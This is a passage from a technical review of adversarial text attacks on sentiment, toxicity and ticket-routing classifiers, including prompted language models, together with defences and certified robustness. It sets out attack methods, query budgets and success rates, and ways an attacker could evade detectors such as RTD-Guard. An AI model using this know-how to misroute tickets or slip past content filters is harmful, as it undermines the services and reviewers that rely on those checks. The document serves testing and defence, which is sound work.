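Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) tested *TEXTBUGGER*, the best-known attack on deployed text classifiers, on ten services and ready-made models that rate reviews as positive or negative. They could see the scores each model returned. The attack first submits each sentence separately to find those that contribute most to the prediction, then ranks the words in those sentences by how much deleting each one changes the score. For each word it tries five edits: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, substituting a look-alike or neighbouring character, and replacing the word with a near neighbour from a word embedding. It keeps the most damaging edit and requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.8 to the original.

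The table shows the four services from the largest companies.

| Service | Long film reviews: success | Words changed | Short film reviews: success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud NLP | 70.1% | 1.9% | 86.9% | 3.8% |
| IBM Watson | 97.1% | 8.6% | 98.8% | 4.6% |
| Microsoft Azure | 100% | 5.7% | 96.8% | 4.2% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 100% | 1.2% | 95.7% | 4.8% |

The attack changed only one or two words in a short review. In one of the longer reviews, adding a space in "weak" and putting look-alike characters in "terrible" and "Unfortunately" changed Amazon's answer from 100% negative to 89% positive. A ticket service with a confidence threshold of 0.80 would have accepted that answer. However, the four services correctly classified only 67.5% to 84.0% of the unedited short reviews, so many of those reviews were probably already close to the decision boundary.

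Li and colleagues also attacked five detectors of toxic comments. The most relevant to tickets is IBM's Natural Language Classifier, because customers trained it on their own labelled texts. After training on Wikipedia comments, it classified 85.3% of test comments correctly. TextBugger succeeded on 61.8% by changing 7% of the words, while DeepWordBug succeeded on only 9.1%. In the Amazon study, however, DeepWordBug did much better than TextBugger. Li and colleagues had fixed DeepWordBug's edits at 10% of the words, whereas TextAttack's recipe can keep editing a short text until almost every word has changed.

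In a study, 297 crowd workers correctly labeled 95.5% of the original texts and 94.9% of those edited by TextBugger. They marked 30.1% of the errors that TextBugger had added and 38.0% of those already in the texts. They spotted inserted spaces most often and substituted words least often. A billing team would probably understand "in voice" as "invoice" just as well, but the workers were labeling comments as toxic or harmless, which is easier than choosing among dozens of teams.

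The companies told Li and colleagues that they would fix the weaknesses in their next versions, so these success rates describe the services as they were when tested. More recent attacks on commercial services have mostly targeted language models and other general-purpose models, including GPT-4o in the *LBA* experiments.

### Practising on a substitute model

Li and colleagues also edited texts to fool three models of their own, a linear model and two neural networks, then submitted the edited texts to the commercial services. Between 14.5% and 39.5% of the edited film reviews fooled the sentiment services. For toxic comments, the range was 23.1% to 54.3%.

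On the IBM classifier, attacks using the substitutes succeeded 26.5% to 32.2% of the time, about half the rate of a direct attack. Some of these successes may not be due to the edits. ParallelDots, for example, misclassified 27.6% of unedited comments, and texts made to fool one of the neural networks succeeded against it 28.1% of the time. If Li and colleagues counted comments that ParallelDots already misclassified, almost all of that 28.1% could be ordinary error.

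To train a good substitute model, a ticket sender would also need tickets labelled with the company's own categories. An employee might have access to them, but a customer usually wouldn't.

### Attacks without scores

A ticket sender normally sees no scores and can't reliably infer the model's choice from which team replies. If an analyst corrected the route first, or the score was too low for automatic routing, the right team replies regardless of what the model chose.

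Label-only attacks at least don't need scores. But they can't rank words by deleting them one at a time, as attacks usually do, because removing a single word seldom changes the category. *LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposed masking several random words at a time. For a 15-word ticket, the attack submits 15 masked versions and records whether each one keeps the original category. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions close to the original, and uses each word's coefficient as its importance. With a budget of 100 queries, 85 remain for trying synonyms. But if all 15 versions keep the original category, the linear model can't rank the words.

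*LBA* first replaces random words with synonyms until the category changes, then restores as many original words as it can. It then repeatedly swaps one of the changed words for another synonym, favouring positions that have often appeared in successful edits and versions that are fluent and close to the original. The table shows its results against BERT with the smallest budget for each type of text, and those of TextFooler, which had access to BERT's scores.

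| Texts | Queries allowed | Label-only success | Words changed by LBA | Words changed by older label-only attacks | TextFooler's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 50 | 90.7% | 14.0% | 21.6–31.0% | 13.7% |
| News | 100 | 78.0% | 14.3% | 25.4–39.3% | 16.1% |
| Business reviews | 200 | 97.1% | 8.2% | 17.2–34.2% | 32.2% |
| Long film reviews | 400 | 87.3% | 4.2% | 14.1–22.9% | 40.3% |

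All the label-only attacks begin with the same random replacements, so they have the same success rates, and LBA's advantage is that it changes fewer words. TextFooler does much worse here because it uses much of a small query budget ranking words and trying single replacements, while a label-only attack changes many words at once and then undoes the changes it doesn't need.

The random start can change the text's meaning. With 100 queries, LBA fooled BERT on 93.6% of the short film reviews, but when ten volunteers labelled a sample of 50 edited reviews, they agreed with the original label only 70.4% of the time. If the sample was typical, about 66% of the attacks both fooled the model and kept the label. For long film reviews, the volunteers agreed with the original label 90.6% of the time.

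Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, reduced the number of queries by doing most of the work in advance. They ran a modified TextFooler on many film reviews and recorded which replacements changed BERT's answer. Each replacement w → w′ then received the score

C + L + F − S,

where C is the fall in the model's confidence in the correct answer, L is the replacement's weight in a simple model fitted to the classifier's answers, F is how often the replacement had worked, and S is a penalty for changing the meaning. A further adjustment rewards or penalises replacements according to their later success.

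The result is two dictionaries, one for making positive reviews look negative and one for the reverse. To attack a new review, the program gets the review's category from the classifier, picks the matching dictionary and applies the highest-scoring replacements until the category changes. It then undoes any that weren't needed. As described, attacking a review this way uses only the category the classifier returns, but building the dictionaries requires scores.

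The attack needed an average of 27.49 queries per review and succeeded on 99.7% of them, compared with 106.73 queries for TextFooler in the same test. That average applies after 2,000 earlier attacks on the same model, which would have used more than 50,000 queries. The more relevant result for an outsider comes from using a dictionary built on a similar model, with no practice on the attacked one. In that case, the attack averaged 31.22 queries and succeeded 97.7% of the time.

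Five English teachers assigned the original label to an average of 95.6 out of 100 edited reviews, but rated the reviews' similarity to the originals at only 3.6 out of 5. They often called the edited reviews clunky or unnatural.

The method would be harder to use on tickets. An attacker facing a system with 78 categories would need 78 dictionaries for untargeted attacks and another 6,006 for targeted ones, one for each ordered pair of categories. For each common word, Enhos and colleagues used 100 reviews containing it, but about half the banking categories have fewer than 100 tickets in total.

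A customer who gets one reply a day would need almost four weeks to make 27 queries and about seven weeks to make 50. These attacks are therefore more useful to a tester, or to an intruder who can query the classifier directly, than to someone using the ordinary ticket form.

### Edits that people make themselves

People who want to get spam or insults past a filter often disguise words by hand, for instance by writing "0" for "o". The attackers behind the phishing pages in NIST's example also relied on simple tricks. These senders expect the filter to block them, while most people who write to a help desk want the system to understand them, so their behavior is weak evidence about ordinary tickets. It is more relevant to the rare sender who wants a ticket misrouted, and it suggests that this person would try a few obvious tricks before running a search program.

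Accidental rewordings probably cause more misroutes than deliberate ones. Le and colleagues' attack depends on finding real requests that seem to mean the same thing but were given different intents, so some users had already run into the classifier's weak points by chance. A ticket service could likewise search its own archive for pairs of similar tickets that its model sent to different teams. Staff could then check which ticket in each pair was misrouted, without generating artificial edits.

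## Experiments with large language models as classifiers

Most of the classifiers in the experiments above learned their categories from labelled texts. A prompted large language model instead receives the category names along with each ticket. To sort customers' questions to a bank, Ganesh and colleagues told each of 41 models that it was an intent classifier for a banking assistant, listed the 77 category names, and added "Reply with the label only, nothing else" before the customer's question.

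A large language model answers in ordinary text, so a program has to match the answer to the list of categories. Ganesh and colleagues ignored differences in capitals, punctuation and articles, and counted any answer that still matched no category as wrong, so some of the errors they report may be failures to answer in the required form. One small reasoning model got none of 500 voice-assistant requests right because its reasoning used up the 20-token limit before it reached an answer. A service can avoid many of these errors by restricting the model's output to the category names, which the researchers didn't do.

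Some services also return the probability of each token that the model wrote. Multiplying these gives a score for the whole answer:

P(label | prompt) = Π P(token t | prompt, earlier tokens).

Multiplying the token probabilities to score a label makes long category names look less certain than short ones. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a one-token label scores 0.90 and a three-token label 0.73. On the voice-assistant requests, the average gap between this score and accuracy was 6.6 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 33.5 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the most accurate model in the test. Other services return only the words, without token probabilities. Asking the model to state its confidence may not help, since GPT-4o-mini gave 1.000 for every ticket in Gupta's experiment.

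### Searching without scores

If the model returns only a category name, ranked greedy search can neither rank the words nor compare replacements until the category changes.

A tester can recover a rough score by sending the same ticket many times. Language models normally choose each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 1, if the model answers "Billing" in k of N attempts, k/N estimates Billing's probability p, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N).

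In the invoice ticket, deleting "invoice" lowered Billing's score from 0.81 to 0.52. With 20 attempts for each version, the standard error of the difference is about 0.14, so a fall of 0.29 is just large enough to detect. Ranking the six words at 20 attempts per version would take 140 queries instead of seven. Distinguishing the effect of deleting "charge" (0.60) from that of deleting "refund" (0.66) would take about 500 attempts for each. Customers can't choose the temperature, and if it is 0, the answers hardly vary, so repeating the ticket reveals almost nothing.

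Label-only attacks such as *LBA* try different edits rather than repeating the same one. The word-substitution attack in *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) instead prompts the model for a confidence score and uses it to guide the search. This requires some control over the prompt and can't work if the model always gives the maximum score.

TextAttack's prompt augmentation tool edits a prompt, sends each version to a language model and returns the outputs, but it doesn't search for edits that change the output. In the developers' example, the prompt is a request to classify "This movie is great!" as positive or negative. The tool replaces "movie" with "film" in one version and "great" with "fabulous" or "wonderful" in the others, and a small Google model outputs "positive" every time. Because the tool receives the whole prompt as one string, it might also edit the instructions or the category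 names. Testers can avoid this by editing only the ticket and then inserting it into a fixed prompt.

### Reasons to expect more or less robustness

A large language model's training data includes vast amounts of carelessly typed text, so it probably contains many misspellings of "invoice". It also includes words in far more contexts than a company's ticket archive does, which should help the model infer the meaning of an unusual synonym from the rest of the sentence.

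A large language model may be given only the name of each category, and names can be ambiguous. Ganesh and colleagues found that confusing "play music" with "music query" was the most common error for 21 of their 41 models, from many different developers. A small edit to a request could easily change which of two such categories the model picks. A fine-tuned encoder has at least been trained on examples that show how the company distinguishes them.

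Gholamian, Romani and colleagues (2024) report in *LLM-Based Robust Product Classification in Commerce and Compliance* that small changes to the prompt noticeably affected the accuracy of Llama 2, an open model from 2023. A test result therefore applies to the specific model and prompt used.

### ChatGPT and one-word edits

In an early test, Ouyang, MaungMaung and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to label reviews as positive, negative or neutral, as described in *Stability Analysis of ChatGPT-based Sentiment Analysis in AI Quality Assurance*. Before any edits, ChatGPT was right on 89% of the Amazon product reviews and 81% of the film-review sentences. The researchers then changed one word in each text and found that this could often change ChatGPT's answer.

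| Edit | Example | Amazon reviews: success | Film-review sentences: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "fabric" to "cloth" | 36.4% | 52.0% |
| Look-alike characters | | 24.0% | 12.9% |
| Typo | "short" to "shoAt" | 12.7% | 19.4% |
| Same-sounding word | "or" to "ore" | 5.0% | 6.5% |

The film-review figures are much less certain than they look. Ouyang and colleagues describe a test set of 1,101 sentences, but every result matches a whole number out of 31, or out of 25 for the synonym success rate, so the experiment probably used only about 31 sentences. If so, the 52.0% success rate for synonyms means 13 successes among the 25 sentences that ChatGPT had classified correctly, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 33% to 70%. The typo rate would be six out of all 31 sentences, or 24% of those 25. Measured against the same 25 sentences, synonyms still succeeded about twice as often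 as typos.

Some of the successes may also be due to chance. Ouyang and colleagues note that ChatGPT could give different answers to the same text even at a temperature of 0, but they don't report how often an unedited review changed category when they sent it again. It is hard to see why replacing "or" with "ore" should make a review of a memory card neutral instead of positive. The model also changed over time, so these success rates apply only to past versions of ChatGPT. With the same Amazon reviews and settings, the version from December 2023 was worse at recognising neutral reviews than the one from June.

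### Shortened product descriptions

Gholamian and colleagues at Thomson Reuters studied a task closer to ticket routing. Importers have to assign each product to a category for tax and customs purposes, and their descriptions are often abbreviated or incomplete, like a hurried ticket. The researchers used two public collections of computer and electronics products, one with 5,000 test descriptions in 370 categories and the other with 2,984 in 222 categories.

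They had GPT-4 damage the descriptions by abbreviating some words, such as "mobile" to "mob.", and omitting others. They compared DeBERTa-v3, an encoder fine-tuned on almost 490,000 undamaged descriptions from the first collection, with three language models. In some tests the prompt included the five most similar descriptions from the training data with their categories. In others it also warned the model that words might be abbreviated or missing. The table shows accuracy on descriptions with both kinds of damage.

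| Model | 370 categories: clean | Damaged | With warning | 222 categories: clean | Damaged | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3, fine-tuned | 98.1% | 66.7% | | 70.7% | 39.9% | |
| Llama 2, five examples | 96.1% | 90.5% | 92.6% | 86.6% | 68.6% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 83.9% | 81.6% | | 86.5% | 82.8% | |
| GPT-3.5, five examples | 96.7% | 93.6% | 93.9% | 92.3% | 88.1% | 87.3% |
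| GPT-4, no examples | 90.6% | 89.9% | 90.2% | 89.0% | 88.4% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4, five examples | 98.5% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.0% | 91.9% | 91.9% |

The encoder lost 31 points on both collections, while GPT-4 lost between 0.6 and 2.5. On the first collection, abbreviations alone lowered the encoder's accuracy to 76.0% and missing words alone to 85.6%. Abbreviating a word seems to hurt accuracy more than omitting it, perhaps because the abbreviation adds unfamiliar subword tokens.

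The five examples raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on both clean and damaged descriptions, but both models lost slightly more accuracy to the damage with the examples than without them. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that adding examples to the prompt didn't protect models against typos. The warning raised Llama 2's accuracy by two to six points and made little difference to the other two models.

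Human annotators correctly expanded the abbreviations in 80% of a sample from the first collection and 85% of a sample from the second. When they sorted 100 descriptions from each collection without examples, their accuracy fell from 76% to 72% on the first and from 72% to 67% on the second. So the damage made the task somewhat harder for people too, but not nearly enough to explain the encoder's losses.

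This is good evidence that language models handle ordinary shorthand better than an encoder trained only on clean text. It is weaker evidence of how they would handle an attack, because nobody searched for the abbreviations that would cause the most errors. GPT-4 may also have had an advantage, since it wrote the abbreviations it was later tested on.

### Small edits on newer models

Singh and colleagues tested their June 2026 evolutionary attack only on BERT and two older networks, not on prompted models.

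Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B on spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false political claims. They compared their own attack with PromptAttack, which has a language model make small changes such as typos, inserted characters, synonyms and paraphrases. Although they removed PromptAttack's limits on how much the text may change, it succeeded on none of the texts in seven of the ten combinations of model and dataset. In the other three, it succeeded on 1.00% to 1.15%, which would correspond to one success in 87 to 100 texts.

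PromptAttack doesn't use the classifier's answers to improve its edits, so the result mainly shows that unguided small changes rarely work on these models. The categories also differ from each other much more than those of a help desk, where a single word can determine whether a ticket belongs in Refunds or Payments.

Random typos do more harm on other tasks. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, with neighbouring-key typos at a rate of 10%. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, the closest of the four to classification, accuracy fell from 90% to 82%. Average accuracy across the four benchmarks fell by 8.0 points for GPT-4o, by 9.3 points for OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4 in its standard mode, and by 14.7 points for GPT-5.4 when it reasoned at length before answering. Three of the benchmarks require common sense or arithmetic,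 so the loss on support tickets is probably smaller than these averages.

*LANTERN* (2026) compares open models on harder question sets and reports no clear link between size and robustness to typos. On one set, Phi-4 lost the most accuracy, while a Llama model with about one billion parameters improved slightly. Zhao and colleagues reached the same conclusion about size and added that training a model to follow instructions may make it more vulnerable to typos. Missing punctuation seems to have little effect. In the intent-sorting test by Ganesh and colleagues, removing all punctuation changed accuracy by less than two points for each of the 28 more accurate models.

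### JevAdvBench

The most thorough search for small edits is in *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which targets Jev, a commercial "typed decision model". Like a prompted language model, Jev receives a text, a question and a list of options with each request. It returns an option with probabilities instead of writing an answer, so an attacker can use a score-based search. *JevAdvBench* collected 862 questions from 71 scenarios, including support triage, and attacked those that Jev answered correctly.

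The researchers sent each question and its edited version three times and counted an edit as successful only if at least two of the three answers to the edited version were wrong. Language models then reviewed the edits and removed those that seemed to change the correct answer. When the researchers repeated unedited questions, only 0.17% of the answers were wrong, so hardly any of the successes can be due to chance. The last two columns below cover questions that Jev had answered correctly with a confidence of at least 0.8 before the edit.

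| Edit | Success before review | Success after review | Median queries per success | Answers still at 0.8 or above | Share of those that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 41.2% | 24.1% | 578 | 72.7% | 10.0% |
| Synonyms | 27.5% | 9.1% | 109 | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| Paraphrase of one passage | 10.4% | 8.0% | 18 | 85.8% | 0.5% |
| Order of the options | 2.4% | 2.4% | 24 | 95.2% | 0.0% |

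Hu and colleagues conclude that small edits have little effect on the model. That conclusion is fair for synonyms and paraphrases, but character edits changed almost a quarter of the correct answers. Finding those edits took hundreds of queries. In a sample of about 120 cases across the three kinds of rewording, the program's first proposed edit succeeded less than 1% of the time. A customer's accidental typo should therefore seldom affect Jev, but a tester who can run many queries can still find damaging ones.

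One of the questions is "How many disposable virtual cards can I make per day?", with the options limit, balance, location and refund. Jev still answered "limit", with a confidence of 1.00, when the question was changed to the ungrammatical "In what manner many disposable virtual cards can I make per day?"

Jev seems much harder to fool with synonyms than BERT. TextFooler's success rate against BERT on film-review sentences was roughly 83% after discounting edits that changed the label human readers gave. The equivalent rate for Jev is 9.1%, although the attack on Jev used different rules and up to 256 queries per question.

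Two features of the benchmark may make Jev look more robust than it is. For 586 of the 862 questions, the reference answer is the one Jev itself gave consistently across ten runs. Three other language models agreed with nearly all of these answers, but answers that a model gives so consistently are probably harder to flip. The review could also have removed valid edits. On a sample of 52 successful attacks, its stages agreed with another language model's judgement only 65% to 75% of the time, and no people checked the sample.

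Without any further search, the character edits found against Jev also changed 6.7% to 12.7% of the correct answers of eight open models of the same type, and the synonyms changed 3.2% to 10.4%. An attacker who developed edits against Jev would therefore have limited success against other models. Instructions hidden in a ticket, which *JevAdvBench* also tests, are a different problem, because they exploit the model's tendency to follow commands in the text it is supposed to sort.

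If a service routes tickets automatically at a confidence of 0.8 or more, these edits mainly create extra work for reviewers. Character edits pushed 27% of Jev's previously confident answers below the threshold, and about 7% of the edited requests got a confident wrong answer (0.727 × 0.100). For synonyms, the figures were 21% and 0.7%. But the search stopped soon after it found a wrong answer, so an attacker who kept editing until the wrong option scored above 0.8 might get more misclassified tickets past the threshold.

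## Defences: measured gains and proved guarantees

Researchers usually measure a defence by running the same attack with and without it. This can overstate the protection if they designed the attack for the undefended classifier, because an attacker who knows about the defence can look for edits that fool the classifier despite it. A proof doesn't have this weakness, but it covers only the edits that its authors specified.

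### Correcting the spelling first

Pruthi and colleagues put a small network, called a word recogniser, in front of BERT. It reads a misspelled sentence and outputs the most likely intended word at each position. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and the count of each letter in between. Swapping inner letters, as in "invoice" and "invioce", leaves this representation unchanged, while deleting or inserting an inner letter changes one count. The network then uses the rest of the sentence to choose a word.

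A one-letter attack cut BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences from 90.3% to 45.8%. Adding a word recogniser raised accuracy under attack to 75%, recovering about two-thirds of the loss. Adversarial training and off-the-shelf spelling checkers both did worse. The recogniser made 32% fewer mistakes than the earlier network it was based on, a difference of 3.3 percentage points, which implies it still misread about 7% of the words in that test.

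Better word recognition didn't always make the classifier more robust. Sensitivity also matters, as it did for BERT without a defence. A corrector that turns all 180 misspellings of "invoice" into the same wrong word leaves the attacker only one input to try. This result suggests the attack searched through the recogniser and classifier together, which is the right test when the attacker knows about the defence. But the attack never changed a word's first or last letter, which the recogniser relies on. Charmer can change those letters, so it would be a harder test.

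Support tickets contain many strings that general dictionaries don't list. A spelling corrector without the login service Okta in its vocabulary might change "Okta login fails" to "okra login fails". Error codes are harder still, because two codes that differ by one digit can both be valid, so a small difference isn't evidence of a typo. A corrector that leaves unrecognised strings unchanged preserves error codes, but it also preserves any deliberate misspellings it fails to recognise. Replacing those strings with a neutral word such as "a" gives the attacker fewer ways to vary the classifier's input, but it also removes the error codes.

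A service can make a spelling corrector less likely to alter product names and error codes by adding product names from its own archive to the dictionary and exempting strings that contain digits. It should then run the corrector on ordinary tickets and count how many words it changes and how many tickets move to another category. An improvement measured on film reviews is a poor guide to these unwanted changes, since film reviews contain few error codes.

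### Fixed encodings

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) replaces the corrector with a fixed encoding that can go in front of any classifier. The encoding gives a word and most of its misspellings the same code, and the classifier receives only the codes.

Encoding is difficult because different words can share a misspelling. Deleting one letter from either "charge" or "change" can give "chage". If the encoding gives all three strings the same code, the classifier can no longer distinguish "charge" from "change". If it gives the two words different codes, "chage" can share a code with only one of them, so the same typo in the other word changes its code.

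This encoding lets a tester check every input the classifier could receive. Suppose that, under any typo from a stated family, six words in a ticket each have two possible codes and the other words have only one. The classifier can then receive at most 2^6 = 64 different inputs. If it gives the correct category for all 64, the tester has a proof, called a certificate, that no typo in the family can misroute the ticket, even if the attacker has a copy of the encoding.

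### Adversarial training

A service can also train the classifier on edited tickets. TextAttack does this in a loop:

1. Train the model on the original texts for a number of epochs, or passes through the data.
2. Attack the current model to make an edited version of each training text, which keeps its original category.
3. Continue training on the edited texts in place of the originals.
4. Repeat the attack from time to time, because the model's weak points change as it learns.

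The developers tested this with an LSTM trained on only 3,000 film-review sentences from SST-2. The table gives accuracy without an attack and under five attacks.

| Trained against | No attack | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | Pruthi and colleagues | HotFlip (words) | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.3% | 23.5% | 2.2% | 59.0% | 64.6% | 25.5% |
| DeepWordBug, 20 epochs | 76.4% | 35.1% | 4.8% | 57.1% | 65.1% | 27.6% |
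| DeepWordBug, 75 epochs | 73.2% | 44.7% | 13.4% | 58.3% | 66.9% | 32.8% |
| TextFooler, 20 epochs | 61.9% | 40.1% | 29.6% | 52.6% | 55.8% | 39.4% |

Training against TextFooler raised accuracy under TextFooler from 2.2% to 29.6%, and it also helped against DeepWordBug and BAE. But it cost 15 points of accuracy on ordinary sentences, and 61.9% isn't much better than the 50% or so that guessing would achieve with two categories. If a share a of all texts came from a TextFooler attack, the trained model would be right more often only when

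27.4 × a > 15.4 × (1 − a),

which means that more than 36% of texts would have to be adversarial. No help desk receives anything like that. The shorter training against DeepWordBug is a better bargain. It cost less than one point and would pay for itself if about 7% of texts were DeepWordBug attacks, though that is still a lot.

A lower attack success rate can be misleading. TextFooler training reduced the success rate of the attack by Pruthi and colleagues from 24% to 15%, but the share of attacked texts that the model classified correctly also fell, from 59.0% to 52.6%. The success rate counts only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack, and there were fewer of these after training.

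Each attack in the table queried the trained model, so the attacks adapted to the defence. The tests' main weaknesses are the tiny training set and the old type of network. The method also needs many queries. TextFooler makes roughly 125 for a 15-word ticket, so one round on an archive of 12,000 such tickets would take 1.5 million, and the loop needs several rounds.

*Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, describes a training method that requires full access to the model. The method shifts the input in the direction that most increases the model's error and trains the model to tolerate the shift, without having to search for adversarial edits or generate edited texts.

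### Training on single-word edits

Xu and colleagues designed SP-Defense against their own single-word attack. For half of each training batch, it uses the model's gradient to find a one-word replacement likely to cause an error. Each remaining text stays unchanged, receives a random word, or receives a word that is much more common in another category. The last option matters because an attacker may use words outside the classifier's vocabulary.

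The table shows results for BERT, including adversarial training with the A2T attack for comparison.

| Texts | Accuracy before | With SP-Defense | SP-Attack success before | With A2T training | With SP-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 93.7% | 94.3% | 82.7% | 62.7% | 33.7% |
| Film reviews (MR) | 87.7% | 87.5% | 93.5% | 69.3% | 61.8% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 80.6% | 79.3% | 82.1% | 69.5% | 68.8% |
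| Hate speech | 94.5% | 93.7% | 92.1% | 87.3% | 64.4% |

The average attack success rate fell by 30.4 percentage points, and accuracy on ordinary texts hardly changed. BERT therefore seems to lose much less accuracy from this kind of training than the small LSTM did. The news result is the most encouraging for ticket routing, but the attack still changed the predicted label for a third of the texts. On SST-2, SP-Defense was barely better than A2T.

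SP-Defense also lowered the success rates of attacks that can change several words in 20 of 24 combinations of attack, dataset and model. It wasn't reliable, though. For DistilBERT on the MR film reviews, SP-Attack succeeded on 73.2% of texts before the defence and 73.4% after it.

### Combining several kinds of training

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied retrievers and rerankers, which find and order search results, and reward models, which rate chatbot answers. These models score texts instead of sorting them into categories. An attack succeeds if it makes the model score a bad text above a good one, even if the edits change the text's meaning. The attack search could try 256 candidates in each of up to 512 rounds, far more than most attacks on classifiers try.

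Their combined training used simple letter and word edits, gradient-guided token swaps, shifted embeddings and inserted text. The table shows success rates before and after this training.

| Model | Simple edits: before | After | Word swaps by a language model: before | After | Inserted sentences: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 99.7% | 93.5% | 100% | 100% | 31.2% | 10.4% |
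| Reranker | 94.2% | 80.8% | 93.8% | 92.4% | 21.1% | 0.3% |
| Reward model | 93.3% | 62.7% | 99.3% | 97.0% | 2.3% | 0.03% |

The training changed the models' ordinary performance by less than one point. It nearly eliminated successful sentence insertions for two of the models. Word swaps still eventually worked about as often, but they took longer. On the reward model, the average number of rounds rose from 49 to 83. That increase would hinder a customer who can send only a few tickets more than a tester with a copy of the model.

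Defences against one kind of edit often did not protect against another. Stronger training against simple edits made the reranker somewhat more vulnerable to inserted sentences. Tamber and colleagues also found that small search budgets made models look more robust than they were, so a defence tested with 50 queries may fail at 5,000. These results come from scoring models, and the gains may be larger or smaller for a ticket classifier.

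### Detecting replaced words

A service can leave the classifier unchanged and send suspicious tickets to a person. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the ELECTRA model to find words that look out of place. During ELECTRA's training, one network replaced some words in a text with plausible alternatives, and another learned to pick out the replacements. A synonym attack makes similar replacements, so the second network can look for them without training on attacks.

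The detector works as follows:

1. Estimate for each token the probability that someone has replaced it.
2. Mask the five most suspicious tokens.
3. Query the classifier with the original and the masked text.
4. Flag the text if the score of the predicted category has changed by more than about 0.3.

Masking tends to undo an attack because the attack depends on the words it changed. In one example, an attack made the classifier label a sports story as science and technology with a score of 0.63. After masking, the classifier labelled it as sports with a score of 0.98.

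At a setting that wrongly flags 10% of unedited texts, RTD-Guard caught 97.5% of TextFooler's successful attacks on news-topic classification and 98.1% of BAE's. A simpler detector, which uses the language model GPT-2 to measure how improbable a text is, caught 69.5% of TextFooler's and 23.0% of BAE's. RTD-Guard took about 14 milliseconds per text, including both queries.

Short tickets could be a problem because masking five tokens would remove about half of the nine-word invoice ticket, whereas the news texts had a median length of 44 words. The score might then change a lot even if nobody has edited the ticket. Zhu and colleagues found that the most suspicious words in unedited texts are typically names, rare terms and connecting words. These seldom determine whether a review is positive, but a product name may determine how a ticket is sorted.

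The attacks came from a ready-made collection aimed at an undefended BERT classifier, so no attacker was trying to avoid the detector. An attacker could download ELECTRA and reject any replacements it flags as suspicious. An attacker could also keep editing after the category changes, until the wrong answer no longer depends on any five tokens. The tests covered only word substitutions, not typos.

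Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) built *TCAB*, a collection of 1.5 million successful attacks for training detectors. They ran twelve attack methods on three encoders, using six datasets of reviews, tweets and online comments. Their detectors combine a fine-tuned BERT with measurements such as the number of unusual characters, the fluency of the text, and the attacked model's scores and gradients.

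For attacks on RoBERTa, the best detector for each collection reached a balanced accuracy of 90.5% to 97.3%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of clean texts passed. The same approach identified the attack method with 57% to 80% accuracy, compared with about 8% for guessing. But the detectors were trained and tested on the same attack methods. Asthana and colleagues expect many attackers to use public tools unchanged, which seems reasonable. The test doesn't cover attackers who write a new attack or add the detector to the search.

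### What false alarms cost a help desk

Suppose 1,000 tickets arrive in a day and one is adversarial. A detector that catches 97.5% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of ordinary tickets will flag about 101 tickets, about 100 of them false alarms. Staff who see this every day will probably stop checking flagged tickets closely.

With Gupta's penalties of one for a review and five for a wrong route, catching an attack saves four. If the classifier routes ordinary tickets correctly, every false alarm costs one. With a share π of adversarial tickets, the detector is worth having when

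0.975 × 4 × π > 0.10 × (1 − π),

so at least 2.5% of tickets, or one in 40, would have to be adversarial. If a misrouted security report costs 500 instead of five, one in about 4,900 is enough. A detector therefore makes more sense for tickets where a mistake is very expensive than for the whole queue. The best place for it may be among reports that mention a break-in but that the classifier has sent to some team other than security.

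### A proof for a word-count model

For a linear model on raw word counts, a certificate takes only addition. Let d(v) be the weight of word v for the correct category minus its weight for a rival category. The correct category's lead over the rival, called the margin, is

m = b + Σ d(v_i),

where b is the difference between the two categories' constants and the sum runs over the words in the ticket. If the attacker may replace each word v_i with any word in a list S_i, which includes v_i itself, the lowest possible margin is

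m_min = b + Σ min d(v), with each minimum taken over v in S_i.

This works because the words contribute separately. The worst substitute for "invoice" is the same whatever the attacker does to "charge".

Suppose three words can change, they contribute 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6 to the margin, and everything else adds up to zero, so the margin is 2.7. With the worst substitutes on their lists, the words contribute 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, so the margin can't fall below 0.9. Because it stays positive, even an attacker who knows the model, the lists and the proof can't change the category with these substitutions. If each word has 50 substitutes, there are 51^3 = 132,651 versions of the ticket, counting the original. The calculation covers all of them but requires looking up only 3 × 51 = 153 weights.

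If there are only two categories, the correct one scores 0.94 before the attack and at least 0.71 after it. The ticket would still clear a threshold of 0.60, but the attacker could push its score below 0.80 and send it to the reviewers' queue. With 78 categories, the service has to repeat the calculation for each of the 77 incorrect ones.

The sum is no longer exact if the model also counts pairs of neighbouring words, because each pair depends on two substitutions. Rescaling each ticket by its length causes a similar problem, since replacing one word then changes the weight of the others.

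### Interval bounds for neural networks

In a neural network, the words interact, so adding up separate minimums isn't enough. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, instead calculate a range for every number inside the network. For each word, they take the lowest and highest value of every embedding coordinate among the permitted substitutes. This gives a box that contains all their embeddings. For a unit that computes a · x + b from inputs between l and u, the output lies between μ − r and μ + r, where

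μ = a · (l + u)/2 + b and r = |a| · (u − l)/2.

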